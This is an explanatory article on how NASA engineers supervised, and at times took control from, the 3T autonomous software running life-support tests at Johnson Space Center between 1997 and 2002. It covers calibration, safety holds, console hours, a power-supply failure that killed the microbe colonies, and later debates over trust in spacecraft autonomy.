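# Why engineers took back control from NASA's autonomous life-support software

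## The life-support tests and the software that ran them

Regenerative life support equipment turns exhaled carbon dioxide back into oxygen and wastewater back into drinking water. Between 1997 and 2002, engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston put two such systems under the control of autonomous software, which selected and issued commands without waiting for an operator. The gas transfer system moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between a crew's living quarters and a chamber of growing wheat. The water recovery system purified wastewater. Software with the same three-tier design, called 3T, ran both systems day and night for months at a time.

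The software could run for months, and in the water test it could run unattended 98.75 percent of the time. People still kept stepping in to maintain and reconfigure hardware, handle unforeseen failures, change the aims of a test, and deal with faults in the control system itself.

The developers always meant to keep people involved. In earlier tests at Johnson, engineers sat at a console, watched the readings and adjusted the controls by hand. Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues wrote in *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* (2002) that they wanted to free those engineers from routine work, so that the engineers could supervise the system and intervene now and then. Thronesbery and Schreckenghost called this "management by exception" in *Human Interaction Challenges for Intelligent Environmental Control Software* (1998).

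Mars was the longer-term reason. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, 1998) reproduces a planning schedule that gave each member of a Mars crew one hour a day to monitor, inspect, calibrate, maintain and repair equipment. The four-person crew of a 90-day closed test at Johnson had spent roughly 1.5 hours each day on maintenance and repair, with engineers outside to help at any hour. That test used only a small part of the equipment a Mars base would need.

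### The gas transfer system

In the fall of 1997, two men and two women lived for 91 days in a closed chamber at Johnson Space Center. The test was Phase III of a program on life support for the Moon and Mars. Wheat grew in a separate sealed chamber, ten feet across, and gave off enough oxygen for one of the four people. More conventional physical and chemical equipment recycled the air for the other three. Planting and harvesting the wheat in four batches, 16 to 24 days apart, kept the oxygen supply fairly steady.

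For part of the test, an incinerator burned the crew's solid waste every fourth day, using oxygen much faster than people breathe it. The wheat could turn the carbon dioxide in the exhaust back into oxygen. But the incinerator drew its air from an airlock that was also used to germinate, plant and harvest the crop, so incineration and crop work competed for the space.

The software held the oxygen and carbon dioxide in the plant chamber at their setpoints, the target values for a controller. It stored the oxygen produced by the wheat in tanks and sent it to the crew or the incinerator. It also chose the best available source of carbon dioxide for the plants from incinerator exhaust, gas removed from the crew's air, or a pressurized bottle. It reconfigured the system for each burn and each harvest. It ran continuously from October 6 to December 19, 1997.

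### The water recovery system

The water test had no resident crew, so volunteers donated urine, shower water and hand-wash water. They washed with soap of the same composition as that intended for the space station, and the staff added prepared solutions to stand in for moisture from breath. *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery, 2003) gives the fullest description of how the water was then treated. It passed through four subsystems, which together had more than 200 sensors and actuators (an actuator is a device, such as a pump, valve, heater or lamp, that the software can operate).

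| Subsystem | What it removes, and how | Main control task |
|---|---|---|
| Biological water processor | Organic compounds and ammonia, by means of microbes | Vary the feed pump's speed to hold the water in a separator tank at mid-level; watch the tube pressures |
| Reverse osmosis | Inorganic compounds, by forcing water through membranes at high pressure | Step through two processing phases and a purge of brine, with a periodic cleaning |
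| Air evaporation | Salts in the brine, by blowing hot air over a soaked wick and condensing the vapor | Start when the brine reservoir fills; stop when it runs dry |
| Post-processing | Remaining traces, by ion exchange beds and ultraviolet lamps | Turn on the lamps and an oxygen concentrator when water arrives; send substandard water back |

Reverse osmosis took water from the biological processor and sent about 85 percent of it to post-processing. The remaining 15 percent, now a brine, went to air evaporation, and the water recovered there also went to post-processing. The target was to reduce ammonium from 800 milligrams per liter in the feed to 300 after the biological processor, 75 after reverse osmosis and evaporation, and less than 0.5 at the end.

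The biological water processor relied on two sets of living bacteria. One set lived on the inner walls of eight coiled tubes, each 300 feet long, and used oxygen to turn ammonia into nitrates and nitrites. The other lived on ceramic pieces in a packed bed and used the oxygen in those nitrates to consume organic carbon. A new colony took one or two months to become established, and an established one died if feed water stopped circulating for more than five or six hours.

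Each subsystem had automatic shutdowns that stopped equipment when a reading left its permitted range. For example, if the pressure in a microbe tube rose too high, the software stopped that tube's water and air pumps and issued a warning. A subsystem could also go into standby, idle but ready to resume, as the evaporator did between batches of brine.

3T first ran a biological processor by itself for 450 days, beginning in the summer of 1999. The integrated system started with two subsystems in April 2000 and had all four by January 2001. The main series of tests ended in December 2001, but the team kept the equipment running until mid-April 2002 for a study of antibiotics.

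### How 3T carried out a command

Decisions about oxygen in the gas test illustrate why the software had more than one tier. In *Three NASA Application Domains for Integrated Planning, Scheduling and Execution* (1998), Kortenkamp, Schreckenghost and Bonasso sort these decisions into three groups. Strategic decisions include when to plant and how much oxygen to save before a burn. Standard operating procedures include switching to a spare instrument when one fails and keeping the oxygen concentration in a living area within a safe band, because too much is a fire hazard and too little harms people. The third group concerns the hardware controllers, which must hold a setpoint and react if a device fails to start in the time allowed.

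The tiers of 3T roughly follow that division. At the top, the planner chooses tasks and schedules them. In the middle, the sequencer receives each task when it is due, then selects and orders procedures, which are stored sets of steps, to suit current conditions. At the bottom, a skill manager runs the pumps and valves of one subsystem, using "skills" to issue commands and "events" to check the sensors for the effects of those commands.

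The slide set *Adjustable Autonomy Testbed* (Malin and Schreckenghost, 2001) traces one command through all three tiers. Before a waste burn, the planner issues a task to accumulate oxygen for it. The sequencer's procedure for this task has three methods, and the state of the system determines which one applies. At first no preparation has begun, so the sequencer selects the method that empties an oxygen buffer tank, stops the transfer of oxygen and issues a message. The skill manager turns on a pump, closes the oxygen isolation valve and turns off a pump.

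Preparation has now begun, but the oxygen reservoir is not yet full, so the second method applies. Its only step is to measure the reservoir's pressure, and the skill manager returns the reading. When the pressure shows that the reservoir is full, the third method applies. The sequencer marks the reservoir as full in its memory and issues another message, and the task then counts as complete at the planner's level. *Human-Agent Teams for Extended Control Operations in Space* (Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, 2004) reports that in the 1997 test this took about a day before each burn, during which the wheat's oxygen went into storage instead of to the crew.

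The two tests used the three tiers differently. The gas test needed the planner to schedule burns, planting and harvests around one another. In the water test, each subsystem mostly reacted to its own incoming water, and Bonasso and colleagues found that the subsystems did not need automated planning to coordinate them. The engineers running the test mostly supplied the top-level control themselves, so some human direction was part of the water system's ordinary operation even before anything went wrong.

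### How each tier reported failure

The software reports failures up through its tiers the same way it reports results. The simplest example is a valve in the reverse osmosis unit. The procedure for turning it first reads the valve's position and ends if the valve is already where it should be. Otherwise it activates the skill that turns the valve, then waits, up to a time limit, for an event confirming the new position. The software reads the position from a group of signal lines. A single high line indicates the valve's position, all lines low means the valve is off, and any other pattern counts as "unknown". A valve normally took three or four seconds to turn, so a missing confirmation was soon apparent.

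As Bonasso and colleagues describe it, when the skill manager fails to maintain a required state, it notifies the sequencer. The sequencer tries alternative procedures and, if they run out, puts the equipment into a safe condition. The planner can then build a new plan that accounts for the failure. In an example from Dorais and colleagues, the sequencer turns on a heater but the chamber stays cold. The sequencer could respond by turning on a second heater.

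The developers call this principle "cognizant failure". Every controller works only under certain conditions, so it should be able to detect when those conditions no longer hold and alert the tier above. To detect this, the valve procedure just compares a reading with an expected value and the elapsed time with a limit.

The software was only as good as its instruments. In the winter of 1999, the water team chose cheaper pumps for the microbe tubes. These pumps gave no speed readings, so the software would have to infer from tube pressure whether a pump had responded. Because eight tubes shared one pressure sensor, this would take three to five minutes. The team decided the delay was acceptable.

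Cognizant failure also depends on somebody having written the check. *Intelligent Control of Life Support Systems for Space Habitats* (Schreckenghost, Ryan and colleagues, 1998) assigns normal operation and expected anomalies to the software, and exceptional or novel situations to the crew. Cognizant failure works well for expected anomalies, but for novel ones the software may have no test that fails. In their 2002 article, Schreckenghost and colleagues still considered it an unsolved challenge to build software that recognizes when it is outside its capabilities.

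A person may still have to fix a failure that the software detects and diagnoses. Malin and Schreckenghost planned a demonstration on a simulated air system in which either the air blower or the heat exchanger turns off unexpectedly. The sequencer turns the blower back on itself but prompts a person to turn the heat exchanger back on.

### Automated, mediated and manual actions

Martin, Schreckenghost and Bonasso (2004), in *Augmenting Automated Control Software to Interact with Multiple Humans*, distinguish three kinds of action on the water system, two of which involve a person stepping in. The control software takes automated actions in normal operation, without an outside request. It takes mediated actions when a person tells it to. A person performs manual actions directly on the hardware, such as turning a valve by hand.

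Maintaining the reverse osmosis membranes involved all three. Deposits built up inside the tubular membranes and were removed by sloughing, in which reversing the water flow drove a small ball along each tube to scrape them off. The software started this automatically after a set number of cycles. If the water quality dropped in between, an engineer could order an extra slough, which was a mediated action because the software still ran the pumps. Eventually the membranes wore out, and someone had to replace them by hand.

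Martin and colleagues give two reasons why a person might perform an action instead of the software. Either the software has no actuator for it, as with replacing a membrane, or the software could do it but the circumstances are outside its normal operation, as with the extra slough. Better hardware might remove some cases of the first kind. The second kind is harder to eliminate because it arises when a person judges that the situation calls for something outside the standing procedures.

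Experience in the gas test supports the same conclusion. Schreckenghost (1999), in *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy*, lists the situations in that test that needed manual intervention: uncontrollable events and novel operations, unavailable instruments, safety, and tactics that the user preferred. A user's preference for a tactic could be a reason to intervene even when nothing had failed.

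3T can keep track of mediated actions because they pass through it, but manual actions may leave no direct trace, since hand-operated devices usually have no sensor to detect that somebody has moved them. This is one reason the developers came to favor adjustable autonomy, in which people can change how much the software controls while it keeps running and monitoring.

### Who recorded the interventions

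Most of the evidence comes from conference papers, slides and journal articles by the people who built the software. The two fullest accounts are a 2002 journal article on both tests and a 2003 journal article on the water system. The 2002 article's five authors all worked for contractors at Johnson, four of them for Metrica, whose TRACLabs division did much of the work on 3T. The 2003 article's lead author, Peter Bonasso, was one of 3T's original developers.

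These authors had an interest in the outcome, and they call the water test "a resounding success of applied AI". The details they give are more persuasive than that verdict. The article reports that a failing power supply in the control equipment led to the death of microbe colonies, and that every program the team installed leaked memory, meaning it gradually used up the computer's working memory without releasing it. The engineers were promoting their own system and had little reason to invent these problems. But the article gives only the controls team's account of the microbiologists and chemical engineers who ran the water hardware, and those specialists may have remembered some of the interventions differently.

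Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center who was not on the team, summarized both tests much later in a review, *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support* (2019). The review relies on the developers' own papers for its account of the tests and adds no data about them. Jones acknowledges that automated planning and scheduling saved operators' time in NASA's test beds. The review also cites a 2003 paper by Jones and Richard Boulanger, which argued that simple, low-level controllers are adequate for life support and that advanced control adds complexity without a clear gain in reliability. Jones notes that the space station's life support still used simple, conventional controllers. This is a serious objection to the developers' larger claims for 3T, but it does not bear on whether a particular intervention took place.

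None of these accounts contains a log or a total count of human interventions. For the gas test, the developers reported hours of console work. For the water test, Bonasso and colleagues give partial tallies of about twenty-five halts caused by hardware failure and five or six losses of power to the building. Those figures leave out calibrations, changes of procedure and the many small adjustments that the article mentions in passing, so they don't show how often people stepped in or which reason was most common.

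According to the 2003 article, the control code and the data logs for the entire water test were available on request. The logs recorded sensor values and the commands sent to devices, normally every five minutes. If someone turned a valve by hand, the logs would show it only as a change in the sensor readings, if at all.

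## Calibration, waste burning and safety holds in the 1997 gas test

3T ran the gas transfer system for about ten and a half weeks, and engineers were involved throughout. Most of their work was routine. They calibrated sensors, copied data logs to an archive, started the incinerator's software before each burn and supported wheat planting and harvesting. At other times they suspended part of the automatic control to try a different way of moving gas or because someone was inside the plant chamber. They also had to deal with a wrongly installed flow controller and an unhealthy wheat crop.

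The 2002 article by Schreckenghost and colleagues has the fullest list of these tasks, but it combines the gas test with the later water test. Other papers confirm much of the list for the gas test. Malin and Schreckenghost name incineration, planting and harvesting, and calibration as the tasks that kept a person involved. In their 2004 paper, Schreckenghost and colleagues attribute the routine weekly hours to calibration and archiving logs. The 2002 list also includes computer hardware failures, network problems and data acquisition faults, but it doesn't identify the test in which they occurred, so some or all may be from the water test.

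### Calibrating a sensor under automatic control

Gas analyzers drift, so someone has to check them periodically against gas of known composition. According to the 2002 article, this remained a human job because the work is manual and it is hard to tell when a sensor needs calibrating. A drifting analyzer still produces plausible readings, so the software could hold the reading at the setpoint while the real concentration moved away from it.

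Calibration could also cause problems. The 2004 paper uses the oxygen analyzer as an example, describing what would happen without precautions, not an accident that took place.

When the oxygen concentration in the plant chamber rises above its setpoint, 3T runs a concentrator that extracts oxygen from the air. During calibration, the analyzer sends out high readings that do not reflect the air in the chamber. If 3T is still using the analyzer, it starts the concentrator even when the oxygen is at its setpoint, and keeps it running as long as the readings stay high. The true concentration falls and eventually drops below the acceptable level.

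Nothing has broken in this example. The concentrator starts when commanded, so a check that the command took effect finds no fault. The instrument that would normally show the falling oxygen is being calibrated. A second check, for whether the oxygen reading falls once the concentrator is running, might report a failure. But a controller that responded by doing more of the same, like the one that turned on a second heater in the earlier example, would only remove the oxygen faster.

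Engineers can prevent this error by taking the analyzer offline first, so that the software ignores its readings, and returning it to service only after the calibration. The software must then manage without the analyzer, and Kortenkamp and colleagues (1998) list redundant or alternative oxygen instruments among the things a control system needs for maintenance and hardware failures. Dorais and colleagues report that the gas system adapted its control automatically when someone took a sensor out of use. Switching off the whole control system would also prevent the error, but the 2004 paper advises against it because it complicates the return to full autonomy.

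The developers' accounts conflict on whether calibration interrupted autonomous control. According to the 2002 article, either a person or the software could take a sensor offline for calibration or repair "without impeding autonomous control". But Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Subramanian (2001), drawing on experience with the same two systems, wrote in *Distributed, Autonomous Control of Space Habitats* that routine recalibration required engineers to stop the autonomy software, change the control parameters by hand and start it again. Kortenkamp and Bonasso coauthored both papers.

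The two statements may describe different steps. Perhaps an engineer could remove a sensor from the control loop while the software ran, but had to restart the software to enter new calibration values. The 2001 statement may also refer mainly to the water system, the team's project at the time. The difference may also reflect what each paper was arguing for. The 2001 paper proposed machine learning to avoid recoding software by hand, while the 2002 article recommended adjustable autonomy. If the gas software needed restarts, its "continuous" run included some short stops.

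### Burns, harvests and data logs

The incinerator was experimental and had its own control software. *Waste Incineration for Resource Recovery in Bioregenerative Life Support Systems* (1998) describes it as a fluidized bed combustor, in which rising air keeps a bed of hot particles moving, with a catalytic system to clean the exhaust. The University of Utah built it, and engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center tested and modified it before it went to Johnson. It burned 8.2 kilograms of feces during the test, according to *The Lunar Mars Life Support Test Project* (2016), a set of slides by Barta, a manager of life support research at Johnson.

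Besides saving oxygen for a burn, 3T controlled much of the gas during the burn itself. The planner changed the gas setpoints in the airlock, and the sequencer maintained the airlock's oxygen concentration while the waste burned. The incinerator's software did not run between burns, so each time somebody had to start it by hand and reconfigure the data interfaces before any data could arrive.

Each burn required six hours of support at the console. The developers do not break those hours down, so engineers may have spent a good deal of them watching the furnace as well as connecting the software. Because the furnace was experimental, they might have wanted to watch it even if its data link had opened automatically.

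The data logs were a similar problem because the control computers and the central archive used custom interfaces, so someone had to transfer the logs by hand three times a week. This is a little surprising, since Schreckenghost, Edeen and colleagues (1998) claimed in *Intelligent Control of Product Gas Transfer for Air Revitalization* that 3T integrated easily with a variety of data systems. The claim and the manual transfers could both be true if the team connected the live readings that 3T needed for control and left the archive for later.

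The 2002 article lists the data links and log transfers among tasks that "are not easy to automate". The difficulty was probably practical. Bonasso and colleagues recall that in their projects before 1999 they had to connect 3T to existing hardware and software, whereas they could influence the design of the water system from the start. Starting a program and copying a file take little judgment, so these interventions are weak evidence about the limits of autonomous control, but they do show that a system that runs by itself can still depend on a person to connect it to other systems.

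People had to plant and harvest the wheat because 3T had no means of handling it. Barta's slides show a growing area of 11.2 square meters, split into two sides with separate hydroponic systems. One side used a standard nutrient solution, and the other used nutrients recovered from the inedible parts of the plants. Each harvest and replanting covered a quarter of the area and took three hours of console support.

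### Reasons to take over from the software

Schreckenghost's 1999 list of four situations that needed manual intervention does not include an example of each, but the other accounts of the test contain likely ones.

The clearest example of a safety hold is the one on carbon dioxide. 3T normally injected the gas into the plant chamber to keep the wheat growing, but too much of it is dangerous to people. The 2002 article gives the rule against injecting it while people were in the chamber as an example of why engineers temporarily suspended automatic control. They could suspend it for a single procedure or a whole subsystem.

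The software's ordinary goal was wrong while someone was inside the chamber. It would normally respond to a low carbon dioxide reading by injecting more, so the hold had to prevent injection even when the reading was correct and the equipment was working. The hold also had to end when the person left, because the wheat would eventually run short of carbon dioxide. 3T continued to monitor the chamber and issue warnings during manual control, which offered some protection if an engineer forgot to lift a hold.

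An instrument could be unavailable because it was offline for calibration or repair, or because the system had no suitable sensor for a measurement. Dorais and colleagues report that when the 3T software needed the result of a laboratory analysis, it requested the result from the test engineers, who supplied the number in place of a sensor.

Engineers could switch off the automatic control of either oxygen or carbon dioxide, reroute the gas by hand to try a new tactic, and then return control to the software. They could also adjust setpoints and alarm thresholds while the software ran. The 2002 article describes this tuning as necessary throughout both tests, because nobody had run biological air regeneration or water recovery for that long before.

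During the ten-and-a-half-week run, people revised 3T's strategies as they learned how the system behaved, so 3T was not simply following strategies that its developers had settled in advance. Neither Dorais and colleagues nor the 2002 article describes a particular change of tactic or how well it worked.

Some of this tuning would presumably disappear in a mature system. But Kortenkamp and colleagues point out in their 2001 paper that a life support system keeps changing as people and plants adapt and parts such as filters wear out or clog. Even strategies that the original engineers had tuned well for the start of a mission might need revision later.

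**Uncontrollable events and novel operations.** During the test, the team discovered that someone had installed a flow controller with its signals reversed, so 1 meant no flow and 0 meant flow. The 2004 paper reports that the engineers wrote a control procedure that allowed for the reversal, to avoid the cost of reinstalling the device.

This software change compensated for a mistake in the hardware. It would have taken little work, and it let the test continue, but it also made the control code depend on the mistake. If a technician had later fixed the installation without also changing the procedure, the software would have been wrong again. Workarounds like this depend on people keeping a record of why the code differs from the original design.

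The same paper describes a change to the crew's water supply, which was outside the gas transfer system. During the test, the team learned that residual iodine in the drinking water was unhealthy for the crew, so they added an ion exchange bed to remove it from the water used for drinking and preparing food. They made this change even though the existing equipment had not necessarily failed.

The wheat caused a longer-lasting problem. According to the 2002 article, nutrient leaching led to the loss of wheat crops, so people had to plant extra crops and adjust the nutrient balance by hand. The article gives this as an example of the surprising behavior of biological systems, which it describes as more sensitive to their environment than physical and chemical equipment.

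Barta instead attributes the problem to the first crops taking up too much potassium and phosphorus, which left later crops short of nutrients. The shortage affected their growth, yield and resistance to disease, and a *Fusarium* fungus infected some of the stressed plants. In the slides, Barta calls nutrient management "inadequate" and does not mention leaching.

Barta's explanation of the cause is probably more reliable. The slides come from the life support side and describe a sequence of effects in the crop, whereas the software developers mention the problem in half a sentence. The slides give some support to the developers' report of extra planting, since they record sowings on October 2 and October 7, five days apart instead of the scheduled 20 or so. They also show that the team left the last quarter of the chamber unplanted to save money, which no one could have predicted from the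 chamber's readings.

Under either explanation, the 3T software could do little to fix the problem. It could respond to a drop in the wheat's oxygen output by storing less oxygen or sending less to the crew, but restoring the output required treating the plants.

### Hours at the console

The developers' main evidence that 3T reduced people's work is a comparison of console hours. In earlier tests, engineers staffed the console for two eight-hour shifts every day, or 112 hours a week with one person per shift. The 1997 figures are much lower.

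| Work in the 1997 test | Hours each time | Frequency | Average hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine support, including calibration and logs | 6 to 8 | Weekly | 6 to 8 |
| Waste incineration | 6 | Every 4 days, for part of the test | 10.5 |
| Planting and harvesting | 3 | Every 16 to 24 days | About 1 |
| Total during periods with incineration | | | Roughly 18 to 20 |

During periods with incineration, staffing the console therefore took about a sixth as many hours as before. More than half of those hours went to the burns. Without the burns, the average was seven to nine hours a week, so a better connection to the incinerator might have saved more time than any improvement in gas control.

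The figures probably leave out some supervision. The 2002 article reports that engineers in both tests interrupted their other work three or four times a day to check on the system, but it does not say whether the weekly hours include those checks. If each check took ten minutes, they would add between three and a half and five hours a week. The total would still be far below 112 hours, so the reduction in console time looks real, though its exact size is uncertain.

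The two figures may not cover the same job. Dorais and colleagues describe the earlier figure as time spent at the workstation for "life support systems" and the later one as time spent on gas transfer, which was only part of the life support in the 1997 test. The earlier tests also differed in length and equipment. Barta lists a 15-day test with one person and a wheat crop, then 30- and 60-day tests in which four people relied on physical and chemical systems.

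The 1997 test rules allowed engineers to monitor and control the system only from the control room, where 3T sounded an alarm when it detected a condition that needed a person. The crew had ground support at all hours, so someone was presumably nearby to hear an alarm when no 3T engineer was at the console. The comparison shows a saving in 3T engineers' time, but it does not show that the control room could have been empty for the rest of the week.

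The console hours also exclude work done elsewhere, such as the crew's daily maintenance and repair. They leave out the developers' time too. In their 2001 paper, Kortenkamp and colleagues wrote that even small changes to the equipment or the goals required significant and expensive recoding. An engineer who spent a day writing and testing a new procedure might have added very little to the console total.

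The comparison also cannot show which part of 3T saved the time, because the team introduced automatic control, alarms, a sequencer and a planner together. Jones's objection to advanced control would suggest that automatic control and alarms saved most of it. The team did not run a comparable test without the planner, so the hours saved by planning alone are unknown.

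## The power supply failure that returned the water system to manual control

People were on duty throughout the 1997 gas test, so nobody had to decide whether to leave 3T alone overnight. Bonasso and colleagues report that all the earlier life support tests were staffed this way too, up to the water system. Some of the equipment in those tests needed people around the clock, and the staff "never had to relinquish total control to the software". The water system had no crew and much less need for a night shift. By the spring of 2000 its staff were going home at night, and a failing power supply then killed the microbes.

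### Dead colonies in the morning

The water system had only two of its four subsystems at the time, the biological water processor and reverse osmosis. The skill managers ran on computers in equipment racks in the laboratory, while the sequencer ran on a separate workstation. When the power supply in the biological processor's rack began to fail, the computers in that rack occasionally reset. Each time, the pump speeds went to zero and the feed water stopped circulating.

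The last check of the day was at about 11 p.m. A computer reset after that could leave the microbes without feed for longer than the five or six hours they could survive, and staff would find the colonies dead in the morning. After the first loss, the team needed two weeks to reintroduce the bacteria.

Cognizant failure was little help because the skill manager that should have reported the problem ran on the computer that had reset. Any alternative procedure would also have needed that computer to run the pumps.

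The team assigned people to watch the control system around the clock. It did not know why the computers had reset, and the system ran normally for days after each restart. Both the water specialists and the software engineers were still learning how the equipment behaved. Even in the following year's test, they took about six months to become good at telling hardware faults from software faults.

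Then the resets became more frequent over a weekend, and the water team took both subsystems "off controls". The pumps and valves ran open loop, meaning each one kept the setting a person had given it, whatever the sensors read. 3T no longer adjusted the feed pump to hold the separator tank at mid-level. Any automatic shutdown that depended on the software would also have stopped working, although Bonasso and colleagues do not mention this.

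3T had been running a biological processor for most of a year, but the team still took control away from it within weeks of the first colony dying.

This account comes only from the software team. The water team published its own paper, *Early Results of an Integrated Water Recovery System Test* (Pickering, Wines and colleagues, 2001), the following year. Its abstract mentions no control failure, but that is only weak evidence against the account, because the abstract briefly summarizes the system's design and its first two months of results.

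### Whether manual running was the safer choice

The water team reasoned that a hardware failure in either subsystem was far less likely than a catastrophic control failure. Bonasso and colleagues give no figures for either kind of failure, but a simple comparison, which is this reference's own, helps to test the reasoning.

Suppose that nobody is watching overnight and that a control system failure would kill the colonies. Let *c* be the chance of such a failure during the night, *h* the chance of a hardware fault that would kill the colonies if nothing responded to it, and *s* the share of those faults that the software would catch in time. If two failures on the same night are rare enough to ignore, the chance of losing the colonies is about *c* + *h*(1 − *s*) under automatic control and *h* under manual control. Manual control is therefore safer when *c* is greater than *hs*, that is,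 when a control failure is more likely than a hardware fault that the software would have caught.

In a hypothetical case, the computers reset on one night in ten, a dangerous hardware fault occurs on one night in fifty, and the software catches half of those faults. Engineers would then lose the colonies on 11 percent of nights under automatic control and 2 percent under manual control. If a repair cut the chance of a reset to one in a thousand, they would lose the colonies on only 1.1 percent of nights under automatic control, which would become the better choice.

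The water team compared *c* with all of *h*, a stricter test than it needed. If a control failure was more likely than hardware failures of all kinds combined, it was also more likely than a hardware failure that the software would have caught.

The team may have been too optimistic about the hardware. The equipment was experimental, and hardware failures halted the later test about twenty-five times. But many of those failures would not have killed the microbes overnight. With nobody in the building, *s* was probably also small, because 3T could shut down a tube and send a warning but could not replace a broken pump.

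Manual control also risked smaller losses. The design called for four pumps to serve the eight microbe tubes, so one failed pump would presumably have starved two tubes, whereas a reset stopped the feed to all eight. The decision to return to manual control looks sound even if the hardware was less reliable than the team believed.

The comparison omits the risks of fixed settings. A tank can slowly fill or drain when nothing adjusts the pumps, and someone has to notice and correct it. The team kept its round-the-clock shifts during the manual period, so people were on site to do that. The team could also have restarted the computers after each reset, but running the system manually spared the microbes those interruptions.

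### Why a new power supply was not enough

The software engineers eventually replaced the power supply, and the new one was still working when they wrote their 2003 article. Even so, the water team waited two weeks before returning control of the subsystems to 3T and kept people on watch around the clock after that.

The delay made sense because the fault was intermittent. The system had run for days between resets before the repair, so a few days without one afterwards proved little. If resets had been arriving at random about once every four days, for example, an unrepaired system would have had a 37 percent chance of getting through four days without one, but only a 3 percent chance of getting through two weeks. Two weeks without a reset would have been good evidence that the repair had worked if the computers were running during that time with the pumps on manual. Bonasso and colleagues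 do not say whether the computers were running.

A lack of resets suggested to the water team that *c* had fallen, but it didn't test the other half of the comparison, which was whether 3T would catch a hardware fault.

That reason came when a pump on the microbe tubes failed and 3T detected it. The water team then cancelled the round-the-clock shifts. Bonasso and colleagues date this to "two weeks later", which probably means two weeks after 3T resumed control, or about a month after the repair. They do not explain how the software detected the failure. If the pump was one of the cheaper ones that gave no speed readings, 3T probably detected the failure from the tube pressure.

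Catching one pump fault is weak statistical evidence, and it had no bearing on whether the computers might reset again. But the fault was real rather than staged, and it was the kind of problem the people on watch were there to notice.

Bonasso and colleagues concluded that "the automation must last longer than the hardware". That standard was hard to meet in this project, because they eventually replaced almost every computer in the control system.

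### The return to unattended nights

Early in the integrated project, the software engineers had proposed a goal of 95 percent unattended operation to get the water team to start thinking about leaving the system alone. It was a poor safety target for the microbes because a single six-hour stoppage could kill a colony, yet a week with one such stoppage would still meet the goal, at 96.4 percent.

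The water team had gained confidence with two subsystems, but its manager became cautious again in January 2001, when all four went into the test together. For the first two weeks, the manager let the software engineers monitor the system remotely during the workweek but required a member of the test team to be on site overnight and on weekends.

At the end of the month the manager allowed fully autonomous operation, and 3T ran that way from February 2001 until April 15, 2002. Schreckenghost and colleagues recall that unattended operation was "too radical a change to be quickly accepted", so they set out to prove the value of routine automation before trying to supervise it from their offices.

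Although the system ran unattended, one software engineer was on duty each week and checked it every six hours, including on weekends, over a dial-up connection or a web page. The engineer could see the readings from outside the laboratory but, for security reasons, could not send commands from there, and had to go in to deal with a problem.

The six hours between checks was at least as long as the microbes could survive without feed, so if the pumps stopped just after one check, the next might come too late. But the staff had by then learned to revive the bacteria after the longest gap they expected overnight, so a stoppage no longer had to set them back two weeks. This may be part of why the water team accepted unattended nights, along with its belief that failures had become less likely.

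The 98.75 percent figure comes from the software running unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours. The other 84 hours were downtime, compared with the roughly 338 that the 95 percent goal would have allowed. But 6,768 hours is only 282 days, too short to reach back from the 2001 test to the spring of 2000, so the figure excludes the power supply failure and the weeks of manual operation.

The developers' accounts disagree about how long acceptance took. *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, written around 2005 by Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, reports that the life support engineers would not leave the system alone overnight until it had operated for three months. The 2003 article says one month and gives dates, so it is probably more reliable. It also says the test engineers needed to be able to command the equipment at every level for the first three months, so the later paper's figure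 may come from merging the two periods.

### Distrust as a barrier to flight use

Freed and colleagues use the water test to support their claim that mission managers usually refuse to fly this kind of software because they do not trust it. Its decisions are hard to inspect, and it is often a research product or custom-built software that has never flown. Engineers also cannot test it in space as extensively as they test an airliner's automation in flight.

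Their main example is Remote Agent, an autonomous controller on NASA's Deep Space One probe. Its developers intended it to run the spacecraft for the whole mission, but it received only partial control for two weeks during a non-critical period. Even then, a timing error between its concurrent tasks made part of it lock up in flight, so the managers had some reason to be cautious.

According to Freed and colleagues, a long history of use is perhaps the most effective source of trust. The water test partly supports this, since the staff came to rely on 3T as they used it. But 3T had already been used with a biological processor for months when the water team took control away from it. Freed and colleagues omit that episode from their account of the test, although it is the project's clearest case of trust being lost and regained.

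They also warn that increasing autonomy step by step may not produce savings at each step. In January 2001, for example, the software was controlling all four subsystems, but somebody still had to stay overnight.

Jones explains the lack of advanced control in space life support differently. Only one such system has been operational, on the space station, and there was too little money and too few units to redesign it repeatedly. When its equipment proved unreliable in orbit, NASA worked on improving its subsystems instead of developing supervisory software. The original 2004 specification for the station's water recovery system required automatic fault detection and recovery, but NASA deleted the requirement in 2006 because it was too difficult to implement.

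Distrust and scarcity probably reinforce each other. With only one system in orbit, there are few chances to build up the record of use that Freed and colleagues consider so important. But Jones's examples show that a manager who trusted the software completely might still have spent the money on more reliable hardware.

Engineers still describe trust as a barrier. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) describe a "trust gap" in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*. People don't trust spacecraft software because it has had too little testing, and so they don't allow more. The paper is about neural networks trained by trial and error in simulation, whose decisions are even harder to inspect than those 3T made using written procedures.

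Some of this newer software has nonetheless flown. Hobbs and colleagues tested a learned controller for a spacecraft's attitude, the direction it points, in simulation, then on flight hardware, and then in orbit. They suggest that early experiments have focused on attitude because controlling it is simpler and safer than controlling where a spacecraft travels. NASA (2024) found that no spacecraft had yet demonstrated autonomous navigation across several phases of a mission.

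Other recent proposals resemble the water team's staged return. *Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (2025) first runs a trained agent on old telemetry from a similar satellite, so that operators can judge its responses before it controls anything. In the last of six phases, the agent acts autonomously but can take only the types of action that people have approved in advance. Hobbs and colleagues note that their hardware tests could include deliberately faulty sensors and actuators, though they had not yet done this. Such tests would provide the kind of evidence that the water team got by chance from a broken pump.

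Too much trust is also a risk. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes an operator interface meant to encourage "calibrated trust", in which people rely on the software when it performs well and recognize when it is operating outside its capabilities. Further research is needed to determine whether the prototype achieves this.

The best recent evidence on life support in particular is a small survey by Anderson (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*. Of 123 people invited, 25 responded, most of whom had been astronauts or had taken part in simulated missions on Earth. None favored fully autonomous decisions. They would accept only minimal risk from AI in life support and considered it essential that people could always override the AI.

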